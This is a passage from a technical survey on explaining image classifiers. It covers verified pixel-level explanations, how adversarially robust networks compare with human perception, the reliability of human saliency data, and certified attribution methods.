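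Banerjee and colleagues split the proof at the last hidden layer. For each unit in that layer, the verifier computes a range that contains every value the unit can take when the pixels vary within ε. They call this range a proof feature. The winning class's lead over another class is a weighted sum of the units plus a constant, so a unit's contribution is at most, in absolute value, the size of its weight times the largest absolute value in its range. Their program, ProFIt, ranks the units by this number.

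Suppose the constant is −4 and there are four units:

| Unit | Weight | Range | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 to 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 to 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 |

With all four units, the lead is at least 3 + 1.6 + 0.3 + 0 − 4 = 0.9, so the proof succeeds. ProFIt first tries the top half. Units 1 and 2 alone give 0.6, which is above 0, so it discards units 3 and 4. It then tries unit 1 alone, which gives −1, so it keeps units 1 and 2. Because the number of candidates halves each time, a layer with 1,000 units needs about ten checks.

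ProFIt maps a unit back to pixels by computing how fast the midpoint of the unit's range moves as each pixel is allowed to vary more. The resulting heatmap shows the pixels to which that part of the proof is most sensitive.

Banerjee and colleagues compared four kinds of training on the first 500 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Certified training uses provable bounds on the loss, and combined training uses both attacks and bounds. The table gives results for ε = 0.02 on MNIST and 0.2/255 on CIFAR-10. The networks' layers had between 100 and 1,000 units.

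| Training | MNIST pictures proved | Units kept on average | CIFAR-10 pictures proved | Units kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 459 | 1.96 | 277 | 11.12 |
| Adversarial | 415 | 6.02 | 298 | 9.74 |
| Certified | 482 | 6.16 | 265 | 5.30 |
| Combined | 480 | 3.46 | 267 | 9.03 |

A few units are therefore usually enough. The maps for the top-ranked unit depended on how the network was trained. For ordinary networks, they covered parts of the object but also irrelevant areas. Adversarial training removed some of those areas. Certified training removed most of them but also lost meaningful parts of the object. Combined training fell in between, with less background than ordinary training and more of the object than certified training. In over 95% of cases, the top unit was the same whichever verifier produced the proof. The more selective maps are also consistent with the loose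 limits that Liu and colleagues found for many pixels of robust networks.

This is weak evidence that robust training makes networks rely more on the object. Banerjee and colleagues judged the maps by eye, on a few pictures, and counted any background pixel as irrelevant. That is doubtful for digits, because the blank pixels around a 1 help to rule out a 3. Scoring the maps against human-drawn outlines would replace the judgement by eye, at least for CIFAR-10, where the background is more than blank space. Another weakness is that the small sets prove the robustness of the trimmed network, not the original one, because ProFIt discards a unit by setting its outgoing weights to zero. If a fifth unit had a weight of −1 and a range from 0 to 0.5, for example, discarding it would raise the guaranteed lead by 0.5.

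### Changes that alter people's answers too

If robust networks respond to the same things as people, an image change designed to fool a robust network should also affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered pictures using an ordinary ResNet-50 or one of three adversarially trained versions, and limited the L2 norm of each change. Each of 119 online participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or insect.

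The largest changes in the main comparison had a size of 30, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That is roughly ten times the size used to train the most effective of these networks. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would move every colour value by about 20 of the 256 brightness steps, roughly five times the common limit of 4/255. People can still recognise a picture after random changes of this size.

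Image changes designed with the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. When the changes were designed with the robust network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. These changes could also steer people towards a chosen category, which they named 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the chosen category had no effect within the same limit on how much the image could change. Steering also worked when the starting image was an unrelated photograph from the internet (55%) or pure noise (70%).

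So robust networks are sensitive to many changes that people also notice, and ordinary networks mostly are not. The match is incomplete, because changes had to be about twice as large to affect people as to affect a second robust network of the same kind. The experiment starts with changes that affect the network and tests whether they affect people, so it could miss things that only people respond to. It also doesn't show which region the network uses, since a change could make a dog's face appear anywhere in the picture.

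Some small changes that fool networks also alter what people see, which complicates the usual measure of robustness because it assumes that small changes never do. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks on a robust classifier for small photographs, in which each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of its range. Successful attacks "not infrequently" changed how people perceived the picture too. Some of the errors that benchmarks count against a network may therefore be reasonable answers.

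Newer tests on larger networks show a wider gap. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair of networks, they searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that one network confidently labelled, say, "lion" and the other "race car". They did this instead of changing pixels directly so that people could still make sense of the pictures. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, giving ten judgements for each of 1,008 pictures.

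On the pictures designed around it, each network agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The two networks compared on each picture always disagree, so exactly one of them matches each human answer, and the average over the four networks has to be 50%. The gap is therefore weaker evidence against the networks than it looks, but the scores do show that none of the four matched people's answers much more often than the others.

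A fairer figure comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks' agreement was therefore a little over half as far above 50% as the participants'. The pictures are still unusually hard, because Reznik and colleagues chose them to make robust networks disagree.

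Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, approached the gap from the other side, by looking at everything a network accepts as a cat. They started with random noise, adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that it saw the class, and repeated this many times. Then they measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. If λⱼ is the variance along direction j, their main measure is

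(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²,

which equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line and equals the number of input features if it is the same in every direction. Photographs of a CIFAR-10 class scored about 10. The pictures that an ordinary network accepted scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, which means that it confidently classifies a vast range of images that people would call noise.

Across 18 networks, the score fell as robustness rose, but even the most robust networks scored far higher than the photographs. The accepted pictures began to look right to people only for a few classes with the lowest scores. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because people also recognise cats in drawings, cartoons and damaged photographs, which such photo collections don't include, but that seems unlikely to explain a factor of 300.

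These results don't show that robust training fails to bring networks closer to people, because all 21 networks in the study by Reznik and colleagues were robustly trained. To find out, researchers would need to compare each large robust network with an ordinary one of the same design and ask people which they agree with. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind with small images, by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte in 2020, in which people tended to agree with the robust network. If that held for ImageNet, the fair conclusion would be that robust training narrows the gap between networks and people but that much of it remains.

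### Robust training and backgrounds

The strongest evidence against the idea that robust networks use the object comes from *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022). The paper follows up earlier noise tests in which a few robustly trained networks were less sensitive to the object than ordinary ones.

Their argument begins with a model that computes a weighted sum. If an attacker can change the input by at most ε, the error can grow by ε times the size of the weights. How to measure that size depends on the attacker's limit. Take two features, one from the object and one from the background, that always have the same value in the training data. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give identical predictions. If the limit applies to straight-line distance, the added error is

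ε · √(w₁² + w₂²),

which is ε for the first choice and 0.71ε for the second. Training against such attacks therefore favours using the background as well, because the attacker then has to spread the same budget over both features.

If the limit applies to each feature separately, the added error is ε · (|w₁| + |w₂|). This is ε in both cases, so using the background doesn't reduce it. But if the background feature's values are three times as large, a weight of 0.33 on the background alone gives the same predictions and reduces the added error to 0.33ε.

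Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for each kind of limit, with ordinary ones. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one, and the drop in accuracy from the first kind to the second shows how much a network uses the background. Waterbirds places land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. For Waterbirds, the researchers trained only a new final layer, using pictures, 95% of which had matching backgrounds.

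| Test | Trained with a straight-line limit | Trained with a limit per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 used the background more than ordinary networks | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Noise on RIVAL10 | less sensitive to the object | less sensitive to the object |
| Noise on Salient ImageNet | less sensitive to the object | no such effect |

One ResNet-50, trained to resist image changes of up to 5 in straight-line (L2) distance, lost 18.9% of its ImageNet-9 accuracy when the images were given random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version. The loss grew almost steadily with the strength of the robust training.

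Robust networks are less accurate overall, which could distort such comparisons, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on unusual pictures by its accuracy on ordinary ones. This ratio was about the same for all the networks on photographs damaged by blur or noise, but it was lower for robust networks on ObjectNet, where objects appear in unfamiliar settings and positions. Blur leaves the usual background in place, so the better results of robust medical classifiers on damaged scans don't show that they rely on the anatomy.

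Another experiment shows why robust training might reward background cues. Moayeri and colleagues gave half of the CIFAR-10 classes a slight red tint and the other half a slight green one, and varied how reliably the tint matched the class. The more reliable the tint, the better the network withstood attacks on pictures that kept it, even though the tint had nothing to do with the object.

The trade-off is not universal. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a linear classifier with one feature that always matches the label and another that matches it only some of the time. Wang and colleagues altered the training data with an attack, trained a new classifier on it, and tested it on data where the second feature was useless. Both kinds of attack made the new classifier depend more on the second feature if that feature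 was easier to learn than the reliable one and nearly always matched the label in training. When the second feature matched the label moderately often, attacks with a limit per feature reduced the dependence in many cases. They also did so when the match was strong, provided the reliable feature was easier to learn. Wang and colleagues confirmed this only on artificial data, because there is no good way to measure how easy a feature is to learn from real photographs.

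Their result could help explain why the networks trained with a per-pixel limit gave mixed results in the background tests. It also suggests that the answer will differ between classes. Water is an easy cue for a drake, while a photograph of a cat may have no equally helpful background.

Recognisable gradients are consistent with these findings, because a robust network can have a recognisable response to water and use it to identify ducks. In the robustly trained network used to build Salient ImageNet, people could tell that some units responded to backgrounds or separate objects.

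The background tests should be repeated on the large robust transformers and convolutional networks that Reznik and colleagues studied, since the 2022 results cover only two sizes of ResNet. Each robust network should be compared with an ordinary one of the same design and, as far as possible, the same accuracy on clean images. Researchers could use human-drawn outlines to swap the backgrounds and add noise to the objects separately. If robust training makes a network rely more on the object, the accuracy lost when backgrounds are swapped should shrink as the training gets stronger, but it grew in the ResNets trained with an ℓ2 (straight-line distance) limit.

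## Whether human-marked regions are the right standard

Most of the comparisons so far count a network as human-like if it relies on the pixels that people paint, outline or look at. This assumes that people use those regions to recognise things and that a network should use them too. Both assumptions are open to doubt, and different ways of recording what people use often give conflicting results.

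### What each record measures

| Record | What people do | What it can miss | What it can wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Paint the parts that would help another player | Context they use without noticing | Parts they only believe they use |
| Gaze | Look at the picture | Anything they recognise at a glance | Places they look at out of habit or search in vain |
| Outlines | Trace the object | Surroundings they need | The whole object when a face would do |
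| Timed answers to partly hidden pictures | Name what they see before a deadline | Parts that the test never reveals | Parts that are enough but that people don't normally need |

Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas during scene classification*, give reasons for caution about gaze, which looks like the most direct record of human attention. People can often recognise a scene without moving their eyes, and when they do move them, they may be checking a place where an object was likely to be but wasn't. A blank area in a gaze map is one that nobody looked at closely, whereas a blank area in a network's heatmap was processed as thoroughly as the rest but didn't contribute to the label.

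Deliberate marking has the opposite weakness, because it depends on which features people believe they use. Sun, Teoh and Guerzhoy (2020), in *Salient Facial Features from Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, asked online workers to draw a box around the most distinctive feature of each of 17 actors' faces. Workers consistently chose the area around the eyes, while a network trained on the same faces also used details such as forehead wrinkles. The eyes may be the best feature for telling people apart, but the workers may also have given the answer that seemed natural. Sun and colleagues leave open whether people can identify the regions they actually use.

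Müller and colleagues compared a convolutional network's Grad-CAM heatmaps with three kinds of human data on the same 60 scenes. In one task, 25 people sorted the scenes into categories while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In another, they deliberately looked at the most relevant areas, and in a third they drew an outline around them. For lighthouses and windmills, the drawn outlines matched the network best. For offices and dining rooms, spontaneous gaze matched it worst. For deserts and wheat fields, all three matched it poorly, probably because no particular patch of sand makes a picture a desert. So the same network can appear more or less similar to humans depending on what the researchers asked people to do.

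### How far the records agree

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) measured the gap between clicks and gaze. It used Clicktionary, a two-person game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture until the other can name the object. The resulting maps were consistent across players. When the players were split into two random groups, the groups' average maps correlated at between 0.79 and 0.88 in three rounds of the game. But the maps correlated at only 0.14 with the SALICON attention maps of the same photographs.

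SALICON uses mouse movements instead of an eye tracker, but this probably explains little of the gap. *A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction and Analysis of News Interfaces* (2025) cites a comparison in which mouse tracking scored 0.86 and eye tracking 0.89 on a standard measure of how well a map predicts gaze. The gap more likely exists because people look at many things they wouldn't choose as clues. Of the training methods described earlier, the neural harmonizer pulls networks towards clicks and Knights's method pulls them towards SALICON, so the two train networks to match nearly unrelated standards.

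Comparing agreement figures that were calculated differently can also mislead. In the 2026 gaze study by Christian and colleagues, two people's gaze maps of the same photograph correlated at 0.25 to 0.27, while maps from two halves of the ClickMe players correlated at 0.66. But the first figure compares individuals, and the second compares group averages, in which individual differences largely cancel out. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, if individual maps correlate at 0.25, averages of 11 people's maps would correlate at roughly 0.78. The lower figure for gaze therefore does not show that gaze is less consistent than ClickMe.

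### Gaze and the centre of the picture

Christian and colleagues trained four vision-language models, which write text about pictures, and compared their attention with people's gaze. They divided each model's correlation with individual gaze maps by the correlation between people, which they call the human upper bound. They also scored simple baselines, including an outline of every person in the photograph and the average gaze map from all the other pictures, which favours the centre as the average ClickMe map does. They then repeated the scoring after statistically removing the preference for the centre.

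| Map | Describing the scene | Centre removed | Describing a person's attention | Centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four trained models | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| Average gaze on other pictures | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| Outlines of people | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |
| Molmo, a much larger model | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |

A map that ignores the picture beat every trained model at the description task, and outlines of people beat them all at the other task. A model's high score means little unless the model also beats such baselines.

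Despite the 94%, the centre doesn't explain nearly all the agreement between people, who still agreed at 0.20 instead of 0.25 after it was removed. The "upper bound" is too low to be a real limit, because it compares one person's noisy map with another's, while the baseline averages thousands of viewings. If each gaze map is a shared pattern plus personal variation, a perfect map of the shared pattern would score about 0.5, the square root of 0.25. The centre map scored 0.23, less than half of that, and so did the best trained model.

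The best model also spread its attention almost evenly, over about 195 of the 196 patches in the picture, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. It could still score 89% because a rank correlation uses only the order of the patches, not how much attention each one gets.

It isn't clear that a network should copy the human preference for the centre of an image. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) traces this preference to photographers putting the main object in the middle and viewers tending to start there anyway. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that people's gaze stays near the centre both when they search for an object and when they look freely, while the models' predicted gaze does so only in free viewing. Judged against human gaze, the models are less human-like when they search, but they may simply lack a bias that doesn't help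 with the task.

### Why overlap can mislead in both directions

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, replace a single overlap score with three. If G is the set of pixels in the human region and S the set that a heatmap highlights, the scores are

|G ∩ S| / |G|, |G ∩ S| / |S| and |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|.

Three measures compare the heatmap with the human-marked region: the share of the region that the heatmap covers, the share of the heatmap that lies inside the region, and their overlap as a share of the total area the two cover.

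Suppose an annotator outlines a dog that fills 1,000 pixels. One network's heatmap highlights 200 pixels, all on the dog's face. Another network's heatmap highlights 1,000 pixels, 333 on the dog and the rest on the grass. The third score, intersection over union, is 0.2 for both, although the first network seems to use only the dog and the second mostly the grass. The second score, the fraction of highlighted pixels that fall on the dog, is 1.0 for the first network and 0.33 for the second.

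Boggust and colleagues combine the scores with whether the answer was right, which gives eight cases. In a "sufficient subset", the network classifies the image correctly using part of the human-marked region, such as a tractor's tyre. In "sufficient context", it does so using something outside that region, such as a helmet in a photograph of a snowmobile. High overlap can also accompany a wrong answer. One network highlighted the right vehicle but answered "motor scooter" where the label was "moped", an error that reflects the choice of label more than a fault in the network.

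Overlap can be low because the annotator marked the wrong region. Boggust and colleagues point out that a person may need only the face to recognise a dog, but may need the ice rink to recognise a small black disc as a hockey puck. A network may also need areas that nobody would mark, such as the blank pixels in VeriX's explanations of digits.

The measured agreement also depends on the choice of heatmap. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues compared Clicktionary maps with heatmaps of a single network, VGG16. A method that passes the class score back through the layers gave a correlation of 0.33, while a simple sensitivity map gave 0.03. A low score may therefore reflect the heatmap rather than the network. Colin and colleagues also found that a high score does not guarantee that people would understand what the network responds to.

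### Whether a network uses the parts as people do

Fel and colleagues distinguish where the important parts of an image are from how an observer uses them to reach a decision, and they test the latter with a timed animal task. At each level of difficulty, every picture shows the same number of important pixels against a background of noise. They plot accuracy against the share of important pixels revealed to get a decision curve. The time limit caused volunteers to make mistakes, so Fel and colleagues rescaled the curves and compared how quickly each one rises.

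If people came close to their best accuracy with a tenth of the important pixels and a network needed half of them, the network would be less able to use the clues that help people most. The ordinary ViT fell short of people and of its harmonized version in this way.

Oddly, though, the ordinary network that best matched people was BagNet33, which adds up evidence from small patches and can't detect an object's overall shape. A network can therefore produce a curve similar to people's while processing images differently. The deadline also limits the comparison to fast recognition, and the noise around the visible parts may cause errors in networks that weren't trained on such pictures.

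### Whether a network makes the same mistakes

Comparing mistakes requires neither heatmaps nor marked regions. *Error consistency* measures how often two observers are right and wrong on the same pictures, beyond what chance would produce. If each gets 80% right, chance alone makes both right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is

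(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

*Misclassification agreement* looks at the pictures that both get wrong and measures how often they choose the same wrong label.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to photographs distorted by blur, noise, low contrast and so on. They grouped the distortions by how much accuracy people lost, because a blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 5 aren't equally hard. They excluded distortions so severe that people were guessing, because mistakes at that level aren't very informative.

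Under mild distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than transformers, although the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortions, the transformers' mistakes were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blur and noise. Vision-language models (versions of CLIP and BLIP) did well at both levels. On mildly distorted pictures, several models chose people's wrong labels almost as often as other people did. Overall, though, Xu and colleagues conclude that no model agrees with people nearly as closely as people agree with one another.

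Only four people saw each distortion, so each estimate of human agreement comes from six pairs of people. The models are older than today's general-purpose systems, which may behave differently. The test also can't show which part of the picture led to a shared mistake, so it complements the region-based tests but can't replace them.

### When an attack fools people too

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used CIFAR-10 to measure how often small changes that fool a robust network also fool people. They trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of test pictures under a standard set of attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong.

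On average, the participants classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, and each did at least 21% worse than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because the original label no longer fitted. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most participants made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. Even if people classified all the remaining test pictures correctly, their accuracy under this attack would be about 90%.

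All three people were on the research team, and CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, so the share of invalid pictures could be quite different with other people or larger pictures. Still, the result fits the earlier finding by Gaziv and colleagues that image changes designed with robust networks alter people's answers.

A picture's original label may no longer match what people see once the picture is altered. If a change within ε makes most viewers see a deer instead of a horse, a network that still outputs "horse" is robust but wrong, and a uniform certificate for that picture would guarantee the mistake. Asking people to label the altered pictures would give a fairer standard, but it would take far more work than reusing the original labels.

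### Whether a match is desirable

Trust is part of the case for matching people. *Sparks of Explainability* describes the aim of imitating human explanations as being "right for the right reasons". Xu and colleagues add that people can more easily predict a model that makes human-like errors, and that such a model probably relies on features that remain reliable when image quality drops.

There are also good reasons for a classifier to use features outside human-marked regions. A classifier that gives a second reading of medical scans is more useful if its mistakes differ from the doctor's, because each can catch what the other misses. An unfamiliar pattern may also be a real sign of disease. Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. When its heatmap covered the lesion and some of the skin around it, the dermatologist was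 intrigued, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible border. But when heatmaps fell on artefacts that appeared only in the benign pictures, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." Both kinds of heatmap included areas outside the lesion, so measuring distance from the human-marked region couldn't distinguish a possible discovery from a flaw in the data.

The right standard depends largely on where the labels come from. Fel and colleagues note that some medical labels rest on biological facts, so a network can be more accurate than people in a meaningful sense. ImageNet's labels are noisy, and a network that beats people there may partly be exploiting shortcuts. Matching people is therefore a more sensible goal for everyday objects, which people name, than for tumours. When a network relies on an unfamiliar pattern in a medical image, checking its accuracy on patients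 from other clinics is a better test than measuring overlap with human-marked regions.

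## Whether certificates can reach large image classifiers

Most comparisons between networks and people use ImageNet classifiers, while most proofs about individual pixels concern small networks that classify handwritten digits and small traffic signs. According to De Palma and colleagues, before 2026 researchers could compute minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. So nobody can yet prove, for a network that scores well on the ClickMe maps, that its answer depends on the pixels people marked.

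### Why the cost grows

The deletion algorithm tests every pixel at least once, and each test is an NP-complete problem for a ReLU network. VeriX took about three minutes per digit on a network with 20 hidden units. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels needs 50,176 tests, compared with 784 for a digit. If each test ran to a 60-second limit, one photograph would take about 35 days.

The tests also get harder as the program runs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* points out that each pixel the program frees is one more that can vary in the next test.

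Running the tests in parallel doesn't solve this. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) explain in *FAME* that changing either of two pixels alone may not affect the answer even though changing both flips it, as in the earlier classifier that looks at the larger of two pixels. A program therefore can't free both pixels based on two separate proofs.

FAME uses linear bounds to calculate the most that each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead. It frees a group of pixels, meaning it lets them vary, if their total is less than the guaranteed lead. Suppose that lead is 5 and five pixels could reduce it by 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. FAME can free the first three together, because they reduce the lead by at most 4. It then tightens the bounds by limiting how many of the remaining pixels may vary, and repeats the step. FAME doesn't need an order in which to test pixels, and it produced the first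 explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Its explanations can still include redundant pixels.

### Proofs on a smaller network

Another way to save time is to speed up each proof. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges hidden units that behave alike, such as sigmoid units whose output stays close to 1 under every allowed change. It replaces them with a range that contains all their outputs. The smaller network then gives each class a range of scores that always includes the original network's score. If the right class's lowest score is higher than every other class's highest score, the original network also classifies the image correctly under every allowed change.

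The paper illustrates this with a network that has three inputs, three hidden units and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class B wins by 46 to 15. Each free input may take any value from 0 to 1.

| Inputs held fixed | Hidden units after merging | Scores for B | Scores for A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 31 to 59 | 12 to 28 | proof |
| 3 | 1 | 17 to 59 | 4 to 28 | undecided |
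| 3 | 2 | 37 to 55 | 8 to 22 | proof |

In the second row the ranges overlap, so the program looks for a counterexample in the merged network and runs it through the original. If the original network also changes its answer, the pixel has to stay fixed. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, and the program splits some of the merged units and tries again, as in the third row. It starts with 10% of the units and adds 10% each time. If every test is conclusive, it ends with the same explanation as the ordinary search on the full network.

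The method cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 1,838 to 1,180 seconds for CIFAR-10 and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds for traffic signs. These reductions are useful, but a sign still takes nearly three hours. The allowed pixel changes were also tiny. For CIFAR-10, ε was 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

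### Faster searches with FaVeX

De Palma and colleagues speed up the search itself. Their program, FaVeX, first tries to free all the pixels at once. If the proof fails, it halves the set and tries each half. Once it reaches a single pixel that it can't free, it tests the rest one by one, because proofs for more large groups are unlikely to succeed.

FaVeX also reuses work from the previous test, since each new test usually adds only one pixel. It starts the new proof from the ReLU cases into which the verifier split the previous one. To search for counterexamples, it takes the altered picture that came closest to a wrong answer in the previous test and changes only the new pixel.

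On a CIFAR-10 network with 100 ReLUs, this reduced the average time from 468 seconds, when testing one pixel at a time, to 14 seconds. Both methods produced explanations of about 204 pixels.

For larger networks, De Palma and colleagues also had to change what counts as an explanation. With a limit of 60 seconds per test, the usual search found no counterexamples on networks with about 24,600 or 230,000 ReLUs. It kept hundreds of pixels fixed only because the verifier timed out.

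Their alternative sorts pixels into three groups: those the verifier has proved can vary together, those for which it found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. Undecided pixels stay free to vary in later tests, which gives the verifier more ways to find a counterexample. In an example with nine inputs, the verifier frees inputs 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for input 6 and runs out of time on input 7. The usual search then fixes input 7, frees input 8 and runs out of time again on input 9. If input 7 stays free to vary instead, the verifier finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9.

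The table gives averages over ten pictures for the smaller network and three for the larger one.

| ReLUs | Pictures and ε | Pixels with a counterexample | Undecided pixels | Minutes per picture | Minutes with the usual definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | digits, 0.25 | 160 | 94 | 10 | 45 |
| 24,600 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 210 | 252 | 19 | 150 |
| 230,000 | digits, 0.25 | 207 | 249 | 74 | 239 |
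| 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 467 | 266 | 109 | 425 |

Most of the gain on the large networks comes from the new definition. With that definition, testing pixels one at a time on the largest CIFAR-10 network took 6,869 seconds, while FaVeX took 6,533, only 5% less. On digits, FaVeX saved 44%. Reusing the ReLU cases helped on small networks but made almost no difference on either large one.

### What the undecided pixels cost

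For the largest digit network, the guarantee holds only if 457 of the 784 pixels keep their values, and more than half of those 457 are undecided. The network may ignore an undecided pixel, or a longer search might have found a counterexample. The number of pixels in each group also depends on the testing order. With a different order, the largest CIFAR-10 network had 522 pixels with counterexamples and 214 undecided, instead of 467 and 266.

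The undecided pixels also weaken the evidence about the other pixels. In VeriX with a complete verifier, each counterexample has to change the pixel under test. In FaVeX's version, the undecided pixels vary too, and nobody has proved that they are harmless, so a counterexample might work without changing the pixel under test.

Restoring the new pixel to its original value in the counterexample and running the network again would settle many of these cases. If the original label returns, the network relies on that pixel; otherwise, the counterexample shows only that at least one of the undecided pixels matters. This check would take one run per pixel, a tiny fraction of the time the proofs take.

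The networks were also trained in a way that made them easy to verify. De Palma and colleagues note that an explanation still takes about an hour, and that these networks are small compared with those in many real applications. They tested only feedforward ReLU networks, while many of the ImageNet models in the human comparisons are transformers. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which looks for sufficient and minimal sets of concepts instead of pixels, also leaves recent transformer designs to future work.

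Another option is to use a model that is easier to verify. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) works with models that apply a small separate network to each input feature and add up the results. The number of proofs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But a model that scores each pixel separately can't respond to how pixels combine into a shape, so it is a poor replacement for an image classifier.

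### Certifying a heatmap

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applies randomized smoothing, which works on networks of any size, to attribution maps. The method treats the map as a segmentation, in which every pixel has its own label.

The first step is to threshold the map. The K% of pixels with the highest scores get the label 1, for important, and the rest get 0. The program then adds Gaussian noise to the photograph many times, recomputes the map for each noisy copy and counts how often each pixel gets each label. If one label appears with a probability above a threshold τ, the pixel keeps that label. Otherwise the program abstains. Every label it gives is certain, up to the sampling error, to stay the same for any change to the photograph with a straight-line size below

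R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the strength of the noise. With their settings, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10. This is a small change. It would let an attacker move about 650 of the 150,528 colour values by one brightness step each.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet models (four convolutional networks and one transformer), using 100 photographs that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. For each method, they measured the share of pixels that received a certificate. They also arranged photographs of four different classes in a grid and measured how many of the pixels certified as important for one class fell in the photograph of that class.

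RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best overall. RISE hides random parts of the picture and records how the class score responds, while LRP passes the class score back through the layers. Plain gradient maps did badly at the level of input pixels, where almost no pixels received a certificate. Fel and colleagues used gradient maps to compare networks with people, so their human-alignment scores rest on maps whose individual pixels shift easily under noise. Averaging over many pictures reduces this problem for the scores, but one pixel on one map is still weak evidence.

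The certificate covers the heatmap, not the classifier's decision. If an attribution method highlighted the centre of every photograph, every pixel would be certified because noise would never change the map, but the map would reveal nothing about the network. In the tests, gradient maps computed at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18 came close to this, forming an almost constant grid pattern. They had some of the highest certification rates, yet pointed to the right photograph no more often than chance.

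To test whether the certified pixels matter to the prediction, Anani and colleagues removed them step by step and measured the network's confidence. At the input layer, confidence fell fastest for LRP and RISE. But at the last layer, it also fell steeply for the uninformative grid patterns, probably because deleting pixels in a grid disrupts the image. The evidence that the network depends on the certified pixels therefore still comes from an ordinary deletion test, with the same weaknesses as before.

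### Scores for a classifier that votes

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, offer a closer link between the score and the decision, but only for classifiers that, like randomized ablation, take a vote over many copies of an input that each show a few random features. Wang and Jia define the importance of feature i for the winning label ŷ as

αᵢ = (1/d) · P(a copy gets the label ŷ, given that it shows feature i),

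where d is the number of features.

Suppose a picture has four patches and each copy shows two of them. The network answers "cat" whenever the copy shows patch 1 or shows both patches 2 and 3, so cat gets four of the six votes. Patch 1 scores ¼, patches 2 and 3 score ⅙ each, and patch 4 scores 1/12. The scores always add up to the class's share of the vote, which here is ⅔. The classifier has already computed all the votes, so the scores take almost no extra time.

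Two redundant features that contribute equally also get the same score, whereas a minimal explanation omits one of them. Wang and Jia prove that, for the voting classifier, the scores always rank features in the same order as Shapley values.

Wang and Jia's certificate covers attacks that change the classifier's answer by altering up to T features. The attacker can influence only the copies that show an altered feature, so the altered features tend to gain importance for the new label. Wang and Jia calculate how many of the altered features must appear among the most important ones. They mostly tested text classifiers, but they also tried images divided into 256 patches, with 95% of the patches hidden in each copy and the top 5% reported as important.

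| Pictures | Accuracy | Detected with 1 altered patch | With 3 | With 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
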